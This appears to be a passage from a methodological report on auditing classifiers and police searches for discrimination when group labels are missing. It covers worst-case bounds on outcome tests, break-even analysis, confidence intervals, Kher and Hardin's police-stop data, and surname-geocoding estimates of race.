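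Worst-case bounds are harder to find if the auditor also adjusts for age or region with a regression. Fankhauser and Peled (2026), in *Sharp Identification for Regressions with Interval-Observed and Missing Covariates*, developed a method for that case and tried it on a study of whether impatient students are less likely to finish high school on time. Each student's impatience was known only to within a range. Using the midpoint of each range gave a 95% confidence interval of −0.152 to −0.020 for the effect. Their method, which allows any value in the range, gave −0.226 to 0.020, so the effect was no longer clearly different from zero. An older method based on outer bounds gave −0.396 to 0.403.

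A third group, C, does not widen the bounds on the gap between A and B. The extremes occur when every unrecorded person pushes that gap in the same direction, and anyone assigned to C no longer affects it. If an auditor compares several pairs of groups, though, the extremes can't all be true together, because the unrecorded hits can't all belong to A for one comparison and all belong to C for another.

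The auditor could also calculate the gap for every possible assignment, as Kher and Hardin did for police searches in Ohio, where the sign of the gap could change in most counties. If group membership is unrecorded for 20 hits and 80 misses, there are 21 × 81 = 1,701 ways to divide them between two groups. Many assignments may give a gap near the middle of the range, but the auditor can't infer from this which gap is likely, because the data give no reason to treat all assignments as equally probable.

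### How many missing labels a gap can survive

Suppose a fraud classifier has flagged 500 people recorded as group A and 500 recorded as group B. The hit rates are 25% and 15%, so the outcome test suggests that the classifier flags group B on weaker grounds. Some other flagged people have no recorded group, and 20% of the flags on them were right. The bounds depend on how many of these people there are:

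| Unrecorded people | Share of all flagged | Smallest gap (points) | Largest gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 50 | 4.8% | 6.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 | 9.1% | 3.3 | 15.0 |
| 156 | 13.5% | 0.0 | 17.4 |
| 250 | 20.0% | −4.9 | 21.1 |
| 500 | 33.3% | −15.3 | 29.2 |

Group A certainly has a higher hit rate than group B as long as group membership is unrecorded for fewer than about 156 people, or 13.5% of the flagged sample. At that point, if all the unrecorded hits belong to B and all the unrecorded misses to A, both hit rates are 20%. With more missing labels, the recorded data are consistent with a gap in either direction.

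The hit rate among the unrecorded people matters nearly as much as their number. When most flags are wrong, an extra hit changes a group's hit rate more than an extra miss does. Assigning one unrecorded hit to group B raises its rate by about 0.17 points, while assigning one unrecorded miss to group A lowers its rate by 0.05 points. If all the unrecorded flags were misses, the sign of the gap would be certain until they made up 25% of the flagged sample. If half were hits, it would be certain only up to 9.1%. The auditor can tell which case applies because the outcomes are known.

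Missing group records make the sign of the gap uncertain sooner when one group is small. If 900 of the 1,000 recorded people belonged to A and 100 to B, with hit rates unchanged, the sign would be certain only until 5.4% of the flagged sample was unrecorded. A few dozen additional hits have little effect on the hit rate of a group of 900 but can greatly change that of a group of 100. This problem is common because audits often focus on minorities.

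DWP requires a usable answer from 70% of flagged claimants, which allows far too much missing data to determine the sign of the hit-rate gap in this example. If group membership were unrecorded for 30% of the flagged sample, with a 20% hit rate and two recorded groups of equal size, the sign would be certain only if the recorded gap exceeded about 27 points, as with hit rates of 34% and 6%.

### Assumptions that narrow the bounds

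Many researchers have found bounds like these too wide to be useful. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, recounts that the statistician William Cochran helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954 and later played it down for this reason. Manski thinks wide bounds honestly describe what the data show. He proposes a "law of decreasing credibility", by which conclusions become less believable as the assumptions behind them become stronger. An auditor can therefore start with the worst-case bounds and add one assumption at a time, so that readers can see how much of the result depends on each.

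The auditor may know what share of the unrecorded people belongs to each group. For example, an agency might hold equality forms separately from its fraud files and be willing to release totals but not individual answers. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops a general method for such cases, which calculates fairness measures for every joint distribution consistent with separate, incomplete datasets. For a hit rate, the reasoning is simple. Let q be the hit rate among all the unrecorded people, and p the share of them who belong to group B. The hit rate among B's unrecorded members can't be above q/p, which is the figure if all the unrecorded hits are theirs. It also can't be below (q − (1 − p))/p, which is the figure if everyone unrecorded in the other group is a hit. (If these come to more than 1 or less than 0, the limits are 1 and 0.)

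In the example with 250 unrecorded people, suppose half belong to each group. The hit rate among B's 125 unrecorded members is then at most 0.2/0.5, or 40%. Even at that rate, both groups have an overall hit rate of 20%. The bounds narrow from between −4.9 and 21.1 points to between 0 and 16, and the tolerance rises from 13.5% unrecorded to 20%. But knowing the share doesn't always raise the lower bound. If only a fifth of the unrecorded people belonged to B, those 50 people could account for all 50 unrecorded hits, as in the original worst case. The smallest gap would still be −4.9 points, although the largest would fall to 11.4. Surnames and addresses can also give information about membership, and *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, 2019) derives bounds for audits that have only such proxies.

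An auditor can also assume a limit on how far recording depends on the outcome. In the worst case with 250 unrecorded people, every hit in group A has a label but only 65% of the misses do, while in group B every miss has a label but only 60% of the hits do. The cause of the missing labels would have to work in opposite directions in the two groups. An auditor who finds that implausible might instead assume that, within each group, the chances of having a label differ between hits and misses by at most a factor of k. By the odds formula, each group's true odds of a hit then lie between its recorded odds divided by k and its recorded odds multiplied by k.

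In the example, the recorded odds of a hit are 0.333 for A and 0.176 for B, a ratio of 1.89. The least favourable case divides A's odds by k and multiplies B's by k, so A still has the higher hit rate if k² is below 1.89, or k below about 1.37. Setting k to 1.25 allows for, say, 75% of hits but only 60% of misses having a group label. A's hit rate is then at least 21.1% and B's at most 18.1%, so the gap is at least 3 points. Reversing the adjustments gives a maximum gap of 17 points. These are outer bounds because they ignore the actual numbers of unrecorded hits and misses, but they apply however many labels are missing. With a third of the flagged sample unrecorded, they narrow the range for the gap from between −15.3 and 29.2 points to between 3 and 17.

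### Break-even analysis

The auditor may find it hard to defend any particular value of k. Break-even analysis avoids this choice by starting from a given conclusion and finding the weakest assumptions that still support it. Masten and Poirier (2017) describe the method this way in *Inference on Breakdown Frontiers* and trace the idea to Horowitz and Manski. *Assessing Sensitivity to Unconfoundedness* (2020) formally defines the breakdown point for a treatment effect. The analyst starts with an assumption under which the effect is positive and gradually relaxes it, which widens the range of possible effects. The breakdown point is the largest relaxation at which the range includes no negative effects.

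The 13.5% tolerance is a breakdown point for the share of missing labels, and 1.37 is one for k. When the share of missing labels is already known, it is more useful to ask how many of the unrecorded people would have to differ from the recorded ones. With 250 unrecorded people, the worst-case bounds include zero. The auditor might start by assuming that the unrecorded hits are split between the groups in the same proportions as the recorded hits, and the unrecorded misses as the recorded misses. The gap is then still 10 points.

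Now suppose that this assumption fails for the same share of the unrecorded hits and the unrecorded misses, and that the hits for which it fails all belong to B and the misses all belong to A. The gap changes sign when that share reaches about 68%. Readers still have to judge whether it's plausible that two-thirds of the unrecorded people depart from the assumed pattern in the most damaging way, but the 68% figure is more informative than knowing only that the bounds include zero.

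When two assumptions are in doubt, the break-even point becomes a curve, which Masten and Poirier call a breakdown frontier. For an outcome test, the axes could be the recording ratios of groups A and B. The frontier is every pair in which A's ratio is 1.89 times B's. A ratio of 1.5 in A would overturn the conclusion if B's ratio were 0.75, but not if it were 1.

### Missing labels and sampling error

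Collecting more data doesn't narrow the worst-case bounds if the new records have the same share of missing labels. It does reduce sampling error, which arises because the people audited are only a sample of those the classifier might flag. Manski describes missing data as a problem that requires better data, such as labels from a second attempt to collect them.

The width of the bounds is often a bigger problem than sampling error. Horowitz and Manski estimated how many young Americans in a long-running survey had a job in 1991. Of the 6,812 people in the original sample, 18.4% gave no answer, so the missing data were outcomes rather than group labels. The employment rate could have been anywhere from 64% to 82%, while the confidence interval around each end of that range was less than 3 points wide. The weights supplied with the survey gave an estimate of 79.6%, which is within the bounds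 but implies that 87% of the people who gave no answer had jobs, compared with 78% of those who answered. But other research on the same survey had found that people who dropped out were less likely to be employed before they left.

The same thing can happen in an outcome test. In the fraud example with 100 unrecorded people, a complete-case analysis gives a gap of 10 points with a 95% confidence interval of 5.1 to 14.9. With ten times as many people in the same proportions, the interval narrows to 8.4 to 11.6. But in both cases the true gap could be anything from 3.3 to 15 points.

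To allow for both problems, the auditor can put a margin of error around the bounds, starting with the standard error of each end. Since the smallest gap comes from a specific assignment of the unrecorded people, the auditor can treat that assignment as the real data and use the usual formula for a difference between two proportions. With 1,100 flagged people, the standard error is about 2.4 points for each end.

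An ordinary 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, which leaves a 2.5% chance of missing the truth on either side. When the bounds are far apart, 1.645 standard errors is enough, because the true gap can't be at both ends. If it is at the lower end, the interval will miss it only if the estimate of that end is much too high, since the upper end is too far away to matter. The auditor can therefore allow a 5% chance of error at each end and still cover the true gap at least 95% of the time. In the example, the interval runs from −0.7 to 18.9 points. With ten times as much data, it would run from 2.0 to 16.2, and no amount of data of this kind would make it narrower than 3.3 to 15.

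If few labels are missing, the two ends are close together and the multiplier has to rise towards 1.96. Guido Imbens and Manski published a formula for this in 2004. In the version given in *Estimating the Intensive Margin Effect in Panel Data Settings* (2025), the multiplier Z for a 95% interval solves

Φ(Z + w) − Φ(−Z) = 0.95,

where w is the distance between the estimated bounds divided by the larger of their standard errors, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. When w is zero, Z is 1.96. When w is 1, Z is already down to about 1.68.

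Stoye (2020), in *A Simple, Short, but Never-Empty Confidence Interval for Partially Identified Parameters*, notes that this formula is valid for most missing-data bounds, because the estimated upper bound can never be below the lower one. But when an auditor combines several assumptions and takes the narrowest bounds that any of them allows, the bounds can cross if the assumptions conflict with the data. Some methods then produce an empty interval or, worse, a very short one that looks precise, so a surprisingly narrow interval can mean that an assumption is wrong. Stoye also distinguishes an interval meant to cover the true gap from one meant to cover the whole range of possible gaps. The second needs a multiplier of up to 1.96 even when the bounds are far apart.

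Retraining a model during an audit adds another source of noise. In *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, Tomar (2025) used US census data to simulate audits that choose among several methods for making a classifier fairer. Hiding some or all of the group labels during training changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, but rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. Tomar concludes that an audit should report such a baseline next to any effect it attributes to missing labels. The finding doesn't show that missing labels are harmless in an outcome test, because Tomar measured each method's results with the complete labels. A deployed classifier that isn't being retrained has no noise of this kind, so sampling error is the appropriate comparison.

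### The robust test with missing labels

The robust outcome test indicates a lower threshold for group B only if the classifier flags members of B more often than members of A and its flags are correct less often for B. Gaebler and Goel assume that everyone's group is known, so the rule below for missing group labels is new. It is derived by combining their theorem with the worst-case bounds.

Bounds on the flag rates follow from the same argument as before, with flagged and unflagged people in place of hits and misses. Let N_A and N_B be the numbers of people recorded in each group, whether flagged or not, and let u be the number of unflagged people whose group is unrecorded. The smallest possible excess of B's flag rate over A's occurs when all the unrecorded flagged people belong to A and all the unrecorded unflagged people belong to B:

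smallest flag-rate gap = n_B / (N_B + u) − (n_A + m₁ + m₀) / (N_A + m₁ + m₀).

The test indicates a lower threshold for B under every possible assignment exactly when this number and the smallest hit-rate gap (A's rate minus B's) are both above zero. Every assignment then meets both of the test's conditions. Because the bounds are sharp, if either value is zero or less, some possible assignment fails the corresponding condition.

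The two worst cases are usually different assignments. The unrecorded hits all belong to A in the worst case for flag rates, but to B in the worst case for hit rates. The auditor can still calculate the two bounds separately, without searching for an assignment that is bad for both, because the test reaches its verdict only if both conditions hold.

For example, suppose the file has 5,000 people recorded as group A and 2,500 recorded as group B, and the classifier flagged 500 of each, so the recorded flag rates are 10% and 20%. As before, the recorded hit rates are 25% and 15%, and 100 flagged people are unrecorded. If another 500 unflagged people are unrecorded, the smallest possible flag-rate gap is 4.9 points, with rates of 16.7% for B and 11.8% for A. The smallest possible hit-rate gap is 3.3 points. Both gaps are above zero, so the test indicates a lower threshold for B whichever groups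 the unrecorded people belong to.

If instead 2,000 unflagged people had no recorded group, B's flag rate could be 11.1% and A's 11.8%. The hit-rate bounds would not change, but the verdict would no longer be certain.

To account for sampling error, the auditor can require each of the two smallest gaps to be more than 1.645 standard errors above zero. Using two tests requires no further correction, because if the rule's conditions don't hold, at least one of the two gaps is truly zero or less, and the chance that its estimate passes is at most about 5%. In the example with 500 unflagged people unrecorded, the flag-rate gap passes easily, but the hit-rate gap of 3.3 points doesn't, because 1.645 standard errors is about 4 points. It would pass with about 1,600 flagged people in the same proportions.

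The separate bounds can't be used in the same way to rule a verdict out. Even if both ranges include values that would count against the classifier, there may be no single assignment that produces both. Assigning an unrecorded hit to B raises B's flag rate, which makes the verdict more likely, but it also raises B's hit rate, which makes the verdict less likely. To show that no assignment would lead to the verdict, the auditor has to check the two conditions together.

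### From hit rates to thresholds

The bounds capture only the uncertainty that missing labels create about the hit-rate gap, and they do not bound the gap in thresholds. In the earlier false alarm about traffic searches, no labels were missing, so both bounds would have been 25 points even though the thresholds were the same.

A group's threshold can't be higher than its true hit rate, because the average excess can't be negative, but the threshold can be much lower. In the fraud example with 100 unrecorded people, A's hit rate could be as high as 27.9% and B's as high as 18.3%, and either group's threshold could be anywhere from close to zero up to its hit rate. So although the hit-rate gap must be between 3.3 and 15 points, A's threshold could be up to 18 points lower than B's or up to 28 points higher.

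An inside auditor can get approximate bounds on the threshold gap by applying the formulas only to people who scored just above the cut-off, but the smaller sample makes the bounds less precise. If a tenth of the 1,100 flagged people had scores that close to the cut-off, the standard error of each bound would rise from 2.4 points to between 7 and 8.

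## Police stops with missing race

Worst-case bounds on a hit-rate gap require outcomes for people whose group is unrecorded. Police records often have these outcomes, because an officer may note that a search found nothing but leave the driver's race blank. Kher and Hardin used such records to test how much missing race could change the result of an outcome test. Their data come from the Stanford Open Policing Project, which collects and standardizes records of traffic and pedestrian stops from American police forces. Of the 88 datasets they examined, 77 have a field for race, 45 for whether officers made a search, and 36 for whether they found contraband.

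### Where race is missing

The share of stops with missing race ranges from 0.001% for the Texas state patrol to 99.9% in Seattle. It is 28% for Washington's state patrol and 31% in Chicago. Researchers have mostly dropped the incomplete records. *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops* (Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2017) used data from 20 of the 31 states that had provided records, and left out six of the others because race was missing or incomplete. Within the 20 states, it included only drivers whom police had recorded as white, Black or Hispanic. Kher and Hardin cite a review of 100 papers on traffic stops, only 19 of which discussed missing data or recording rates.

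A nearly complete race field can still be unreliable. In the original Texas records, officers listed only 37% of drivers with typically Hispanic surnames as Hispanic, compared with 70% in Colorado and 79% in Arizona. *Testing for racial bias using inconsistent perceptions of race* (2024) discards the Texas records from before 2016 because of signs of deliberate misrecording. Worst-case bounds for those years would be very narrow, since hardly any labels are missing, but they could easily exclude the true gap.

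Kher and Hardin looked for patterns in the missing data by dividing the datasets into weeks, hours of the day or small map squares and calculating the share of entries missing in each. They mainly used the average share across up to 20 common fields, from race and age to vehicle make. In their toy example, five stops on one day all have a time, but one lacks race and two lack age, so the average across those three fields is 20%. They then measured how closely the average followed date, hour or place using maximal correlation, the highest correlation that any transformation of the two variables can produce. This measure can detect relationships with jumps or curves as well as straight-line ones.

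In many datasets, the share of missing data jumped, became more erratic, or rose and fell over the years. Kher and Hardin looked more closely at eight datasets that had fields for race, searches and contraband and were missing at least 10% of entries in one of them. Missing entries became more common over time in California, Colorado and Washington and less common in Chicago and New Jersey. They peaked in the early morning in Chicago, New Jersey, Ohio and Wisconsin. In Chicago they were also more common in the city centre than in the suburbs, although location made little difference in the statewide data.

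These patterns are good evidence that the blanks aren't completely random, but they reveal little about how the blanks would affect an outcome test. The average mixes race with fields that have nothing to do with the test. A jump in a particular week may only reflect a new police form, which an auditor could adjust for. Kher and Hardin acknowledge that their method can't detect whether the chance of a blank depends on the missing value itself. They suspect that it does, citing Chanin and Welsh's study of San Diego police as evidence that race is missing more often for Black drivers.

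### Belmont County, Ohio

A more direct check is to compare how often race is recorded for searches that found contraband and for searches that didn't. Kher and Hardin give the necessary figures for one county in Ohio:

| Driver's race | Contraband found | Nothing found | Searches | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 45 | 170 | 215 | 20.9% |
| White | 286 | 1,726 | 2,012 | 14.2% |
| Missing | 4 | 643 | 647 | 0.6% |

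Officers recorded race for 99% of the searches that found contraband but only 75% of those that found nothing. The combined hit rate for the two groups is therefore too high when calculated from searches with recorded race. If the pattern is the same for both races, the group with the higher calculated hit rate still has the higher true rate.

The recorded hit rate is 6.7 points higher for Black drivers than for white drivers, so a complete-case analysis gives no sign that officers searched Black drivers on weaker grounds. Kher and Hardin split the 647 unrecorded drivers between the two groups in all 3,220 possible ways. At one extreme, all the unrecorded hits belong to white drivers and all the unrecorded misses to Black drivers, and the Black hit rate is 9.1 points lower (5.2% against 14.4%). At the other, it is 11.6 points higher (22.4% against 10.8%). Depending on the race of the unrecorded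 drivers, the outcome test could therefore suggest that officers searched either group on weaker grounds.

Kher and Hardin don't calculate the point at which the two hit rates are equal, but it follows from their figures. At that point, both rates equal the overall rate, which is 335 hits in 2,874 searches, or 11.7%. If all 4 hits with no recorded race belong to white drivers, the Black hit rate falls below the white one once 172 (27%) of the 643 misses with no recorded race belong to Black drivers. If all 4 hits belong to Black drivers, it takes 202 misses (31%). By comparison, Black drivers account for 9.7% of the searches with a recorded race. This calculation assumes, as Kher and Hardin do, that every driver with no recorded race was Black or white. If some belonged to other groups, fewer Black drivers could be enough to bring the Black hit rate below the white one.

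The difference in hit rates would change sign only if officers had left race blank in at least half of their fruitless searches of Black drivers but only about a fifth of those of white drivers. That gap is large, but it is possible if some officers wanted to hide such searches. Black drivers would then make up about 14% of all searches, which isn't obviously too high. If officers instead left race blank equally often for both groups, after hits and after misses, the hit rate would still be about 5.5 points higher for Black drivers than for white drivers.

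Pierson and colleagues suggest that police departments test the accuracy of recorded race by having someone else judge it from licence photographs for a random sample of drivers. The same method could be used for drivers with no recorded race, and could settle whether the Black share of the 643 unrecorded misses is above or below the break-even point. If 10 out of 100 drivers chosen at random from those misses turned out to be Black, the 95% confidence interval for the share would run from about 5% to 18%, well below the break-even point.

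### Results in five states

Kher and Hardin repeated the analysis in every Ohio county with missing race data and in four other states. In Maryland they compared police and sheriff's departments instead of counties. The table shows how many places had a lower recorded hit rate for Black drivers than for white drivers, and how many had a higher one. It also shows how many of these gaps would reverse under some assignment of race to the drivers whose race was not recorded.

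| State | Places with missing race | Black hit rate lower | Could reverse | Black hit rate higher | Could reverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 87 | 10 | 5 | 77 | 66 |
| Colorado | 32 | 25 | 0 | 7 | 2 |
| Wisconsin | 49 | 25 | 3 | 24 | 2 |
| Washington | 31 | 19 | 3 | 12 | 3 |
| Maryland | 60 | 34 | 0 | 26 | 2 |

The sign of the difference in hit rates could change in 71 of the 87 Ohio counties, but in 15 of the 172 places in the other four states: 2 in Colorado, 5 in Wisconsin, 6 in Washington and 2 in Maryland. Across all five states, the recorded hit rate was lower for Black drivers in 113 places, and in 102 of them it stayed lower under every possible assignment of the missing races. In those 102 places, missing race can't explain the result, although infra-marginality could. The count ignores sampling error, which may be large in places with few searches.

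The share of all stops with missing race is a poor guide to how far an outcome test can be trusted, because the test uses only searches. In Ohio, race is missing from only 8.7% of stops, a smaller share than in Colorado, Wisconsin or Washington, but it is missing from 23% of searches in the state's Belmont County. Kher and Hardin note that in many datasets, officers searched very few of the drivers whose race is missing. Those drivers affect a comparison of search rates but have little effect on hit rates.

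Three of the eight datasets couldn't be tested in this way. Kher and Hardin explain that in New Jersey, California and Chicago, whenever race is missing, the search and contraband entries are missing too. An auditor then can't tell whether a driver of unrecorded race belongs in the outcome test, or whether a search found contraband. This explanation fits New Jersey, where race and search entries are each missing from about 96% of stops. It is harder to reconcile with their table's figures for California and Chicago, which show 0.000% of race entries missing in California and 0.000% of search entries missing in Chicago. In California, the more obvious obstacle is that 95.7% of contraband entries are missing.

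### Whether the missing records conceal discrimination

Kher and Hardin interpret the Ohio results as showing that "more discrimination against Black drivers is happening than we had previously understood". That doesn't follow from their analysis, but they are correct in their more cautious claim elsewhere that the unrecorded drivers could change the result.

Kher and Hardin argue for the stronger claim on the grounds that most of the possible splits give a less favourable picture than the recorded data. In Belmont County, 2,286 of the 3,220 splits, or 71%, put the Black hit rate below the white one. They count each combination of numbers once, to avoid assuming that each driver is equally likely to be Black or white. But treating the 71% as a probability would still require assuming that all splits are equally likely, so that Black drivers are as likely to account for 600 of the 643 misses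 as for 60.

The 71% figure isn't evidence about what officers did, because it depends on the assumption used to produce it. If each unrecorded driver independently had a 9.7% chance of being Black, about 62 of the misses would belong to Black drivers, and the chance of reaching 172 would be practically zero. If each had a 50% chance, the sign would almost certainly change.

Most of the splits give a lower Black hit rate because nearly all the unrecorded searches found nothing, and far fewer of the recorded searches were of Black drivers than of white drivers. Adding 100 misses to the Black group lowers its hit rate from 20.9% to 14.3%, while adding them to the white group lowers its rate only from 14.2% to 13.5%. Most of the splits would still give a lower Black hit rate if officers had left race blank entirely by accident.

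Only 4 of the 647 searches with no recorded race found contraband, but about 96 should have if these were ordinary searches that happened to lack a race. Officers may have filled in the form more carefully when they found something, in which case the searches belong in the test. But the records may instead be of something else, such as routine inventories of towed cars, which officers don't choose on the basis of suspicion. In that case they should be left out, and the recorded gap of 6.7 points would be the better estimate. Worst-case bounds don't allow for this possibility, because they assume every record belongs in the test.

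Ohio's contraband data are a further reason for doubt, because 80.2% of the entries are missing. Dropping searches with no contraband entry may leave an unrepresentative sample, and counting them as misses makes the hit rates too low. Pierson and colleagues left Ohio out of their outcome test because they lacked usable contraband data for the state. Even complete entries may be wrong. Kher and Hardin's table shows no missing entries for Arizona or Massachusetts, but Pierson, Simoiu and colleagues judged both states' contraband data untrustworthy in the later version of *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*.

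The Ohio records all come from the state highway patrol, so a single form or procedure could have left race blank in every county. The 71 counties are therefore not 71 independent reasons to doubt the recorded results. Learning how the patrol created these records would probably be more informative than calculating more splits.

### The effect of race on the decision to search

Kher and Hardin also examined how a driver's race affects the chance of a search. This is hard to measure because police records cover only people officers stopped. If officers stop some Black drivers for behaviour they would ignore in white drivers, more of the Black drivers in the records will have done little to attract suspicion. A simple comparison of search rates may then understate the effect of race.

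In 2020, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo published a way to calculate bounds on this effect. The bounds depend on ρ, the proportion of stops that are racially discriminatory. Nobody can observe ρ, so the method gives a range of possible effects for each possible value of ρ. The method assumes that the police record every relevant encounter. Kher and Hardin argue that missing data violate this assumption, and they recalculated the bounds with ρ at 25%, 50% and 75%.

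For each value, they randomly assigned 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the drivers of unknown race to the white group and the rest to the Black group. They also tried two extremes. One treated all searched drivers of unknown race as Black and all unsearched ones as white, and the other did the reverse. Some results at these extremes fell outside the original bounds, which cover only the uncertainty about discriminatory stops and not about race.

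Most of the estimates still indicated that officers were more likely to search drivers because they were Black. Even at the extremes, the bounds stayed above zero in Maryland and almost always did in Wisconsin. The effect also persisted at the extremes in Ohio, but its direction could change in Colorado.

The robust outcome test uses both search rates and hit rates. It may be inconclusive in much of Ohio, since the recorded hit rate was higher for Black drivers in 77 of the 87 counties and officers seem to have searched them more often too. If including the unrecorded searches reversed the gap in hit rates but not the gap in search rates, the test would instead indicate a lower threshold for Black drivers.

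### From police records to a classifier's logs

A police officer often chooses whom to search, reports what the search found and records the driver's race. With a classifier, these tasks are usually separate. The software logs the score and the flag, staff enter the result of any check, and the group label may come from a form the person filled in earlier. Software does not leave race blank to avoid scrutiny, but staff might have a motive to do so if they fill in missing labels after checking the flags.

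If the log includes the time of each entry, an auditor can use only labels recorded before the check. The result of the check then can't have influenced whether someone recorded the label, though an intention to commit fraud still could have. The auditor can also compare the share of hits that have a label with the share of misses that do, as in Belmont County, and see whether these shares change with the date, the office or the version of the form. A very low hit rate among unrecorded cases would be a reason to investigate whether those cases went through the same process as the rest.

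Separate records also make it less likely that the outcome will be missing along with the label, as Kher and Hardin report for New Jersey. An agency that stores flags and check results for everyone can calculate worst-case bounds even if many people withhold their race. It cannot calculate them if it deletes the whole record when someone declines to answer, or keeps results only for people who complete an equality form.

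The problem that Knox and colleagues address can also arise with a classifier. If caseworkers refer members of one group for scoring on weaker grounds, the log is already a selected sample, and comparing flag rates within it may understate the total effect of group membership. This bias is less of a concern when the software scores every application, though some people may still have been discouraged from applying.

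An agency can reduce the number of blanks by checking for them when someone submits a record. The California Department of Justice (2025) runs automated checks like this on the stop data it collects from police. These checks can't verify that the officer perceived the driver's race correctly, and an officer who has to enter something may guess. An agency that asks people directly can avoid forcing an answer by offering "prefer not to say", but the race of anyone who chooses that option is still missing from the outcome test.

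## Estimating missing group membership from names and addresses

When people withhold their race, or the law stops an agency from asking for it, an auditor can estimate it from proxies such as surnames and addresses. These estimates can be fairly accurate for individuals and still produce a badly wrong hit-rate gap, because the gap depends on how the errors relate to the outcome. The auditor can either calculate every gap consistent with the proxy data or add an assumption strong enough to produce a single figure.

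### Surname geocoding

The standard method in the United States is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on the racial make-up of people with each common surname and of the residents of each area. Kallus and colleagues note that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used BISG in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement with Ally Bank over car loans.

BISG applies Bayes' rule. For each race, the auditor multiplies three numbers:

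P(race) × P(surname | race) × P(place | race).

To estimate the probability that a person belongs to a racial group, the method multiplies the group's share of the population, the share of the group with that person's surname, and the share of the group living in that person's area. Dividing each product by the total for all races makes the probabilities add up to 1. Doing the same with only the first two numbers gives the racial mix of people with that surname.

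For example, suppose that 30% of people with a certain surname are Black and 70% are white. Someone with that surname lives in a neighbourhood that is home to 14 of every million Black Americans and 2 of every million white Americans. Multiplying the two figures for each group gives 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 for Black and 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 for white. The probability that this person is Black is therefore 4.2/(4.2 + 1.4), or 75%, compared with 30% from the surname alone.

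The calculation assumes that surname and place are unrelated within each racial group. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, point out that broad categories make this doubtful. An Asian American named Gupta is more likely than other Asian Americans to live in the eastern United States. The census also undercounts minorities and goes out of date as people move. When McCartan and colleagues applied BISG to a million North Carolina voters, the most likely race matched the voter's own answer 79.6% of the time, a modest improvement on the 71% or so expected from guessing that everyone is white.

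A more basic problem is that the outcome test needs group shares among the people a classifier flags, but census data give them among residents. If the classifier flags Black people with this surname and address at twice the rate of white people, the products become 8.4 and 1.4, and the probability that a flagged person is Black rises to 86%. The auditor can't make this correction without knowing the flag rates by race, which the audit is partly meant to find out. McCartan and colleagues recommend replacing the national racial shares with those of the population under study, but this helps only if those shares are known.

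### Why good probabilities can give the wrong gap

Suppose a classifier has flagged 200 people, and their names and addresses place them in two cells of 100 each. Assume that the group probabilities are exactly accurate for flagged people. The first cell is 80% Black and 20% white, and 14% of its flags are correct. The second is 20% Black and 80% white, and 26% of its flags are correct.

The auditor could assign each person to their most likely group, as Gaebler and Goel did with their loan applicants. Everyone in the first cell then counts as Black and everyone in the second as white, so the hit rates are 14% for Black people and 26% for white people. The auditor could instead use the probabilities as weights, so each person in the first cell counts as 0.8 of a Black person and 0.2 of a white person. The hit rate for Black people is then 0.8 × 14% + 0.2 × 26% = 16.4%.

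The true gap depends on how often flags are right for each race within a cell, which the auditor can't see. The table compares the two estimates with two possible truths, both of which fit the data exactly:

| | Black hit rate | White hit rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate: likeliest group | 14% | 26% | 12 |
| Estimate: probabilities as weights | 16.4% | 23.6% | 7.2 |
| Truth if race makes no difference within a cell | 16.4% | 23.6% | 7.2 |
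| Truth if only race matters | 10% | 30% | 20 |

Assigning people to their most likely group can overstate or understate the gap between groups. According to *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018), the direction of the error depends on how much outcomes vary from place to place relative to how much they vary by race within a place.

The error is easier to predict if surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that the estimated gap within a place is then smaller than the true gap by a proportion equal to the sum of two error rates: the share of people assigned to the first group who belong to the second, and the share assigned to the second who belong to the first. Both rates are 20% in the example, so if the two cells are in the same town and the outcome depends only on race, the estimated gap is 40%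 smaller than the true gap of 20 points. Assigning people to groups also distorts simple counts. In a sample of Florida voters, it overstated the white share by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points, whereas averaging the probabilities cut these errors to 1.4 and 0.8 points.

Using the probabilities as weights is also biased if outcomes differ by race among people with the same name and address. Let M be 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, and let Z be a person's name and address. In a large sample of flagged people, the weighted hit rate for the group differs from the true one by

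−E[Cov(Y, M | Z)] / P(M=1).

The covariance is positive if flags on the group's members are right more often than flags on other people with the same name and address, and negative if less often. If only race matters in the example, the covariance for Black people is −0.032 in each cell. Dividing by one-half and changing the sign gives an error of 6.4 points, the difference between the estimated 16.4% and the true 10%. Weighting always understates the gap when one group has the lower hit rate in every cell.

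Weighting is correct if race makes no difference to the outcome within a cell. McCartan and colleagues think this can be reasonable for decisions when the race probabilities take account of everything the decision maker knew. A classifier's flags could meet this condition, because they depend only on its inputs. But the outcome test depends on whether the flags prove right, and people with identical inputs may differ in true risk. If a score overstates one group's risk, the auditor wants to detect this kind of difference, but weighting assumes it doesn't exist.

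### What two separate datasets can show

Kallus and colleagues asked what an auditor can learn without such an assumption. The auditor has two datasets but can't match individuals between them. One contains each person's decision, outcome and proxies but not their group. The other, such as a census, contains groups and proxies but no decisions or outcomes. Kallus and colleagues assume that people with the same proxies have the same mix of groups in both datasets.

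They prove that disparities are generally not identified in this situation, meaning that more than one value fits the data, however much data there is. For example, a single cell of flagged people with two groups, A and B, has four unknown shares: hits in A, misses in A, hits in B and misses in B. The auditor knows the total share of hits, the total share of people in B, and that the four shares add up to 1. These three equations can't determine four unknowns, so one share is free to vary. This is why gaps of 7.2 and 20 points can both fit the data in the example.

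The auditor can identify the gap if, in practically every cell, the proxies predict with certainty either the person's group or both the decision and the outcome. The auditor can also identify it by assuming that group is unrelated to decisions and outcomes within each cell, under which weighting is correct. Kallus and colleagues consider that assumption unrealistic in most cases, because a surname and an address are unlikely to capture every link between race and the outcome.

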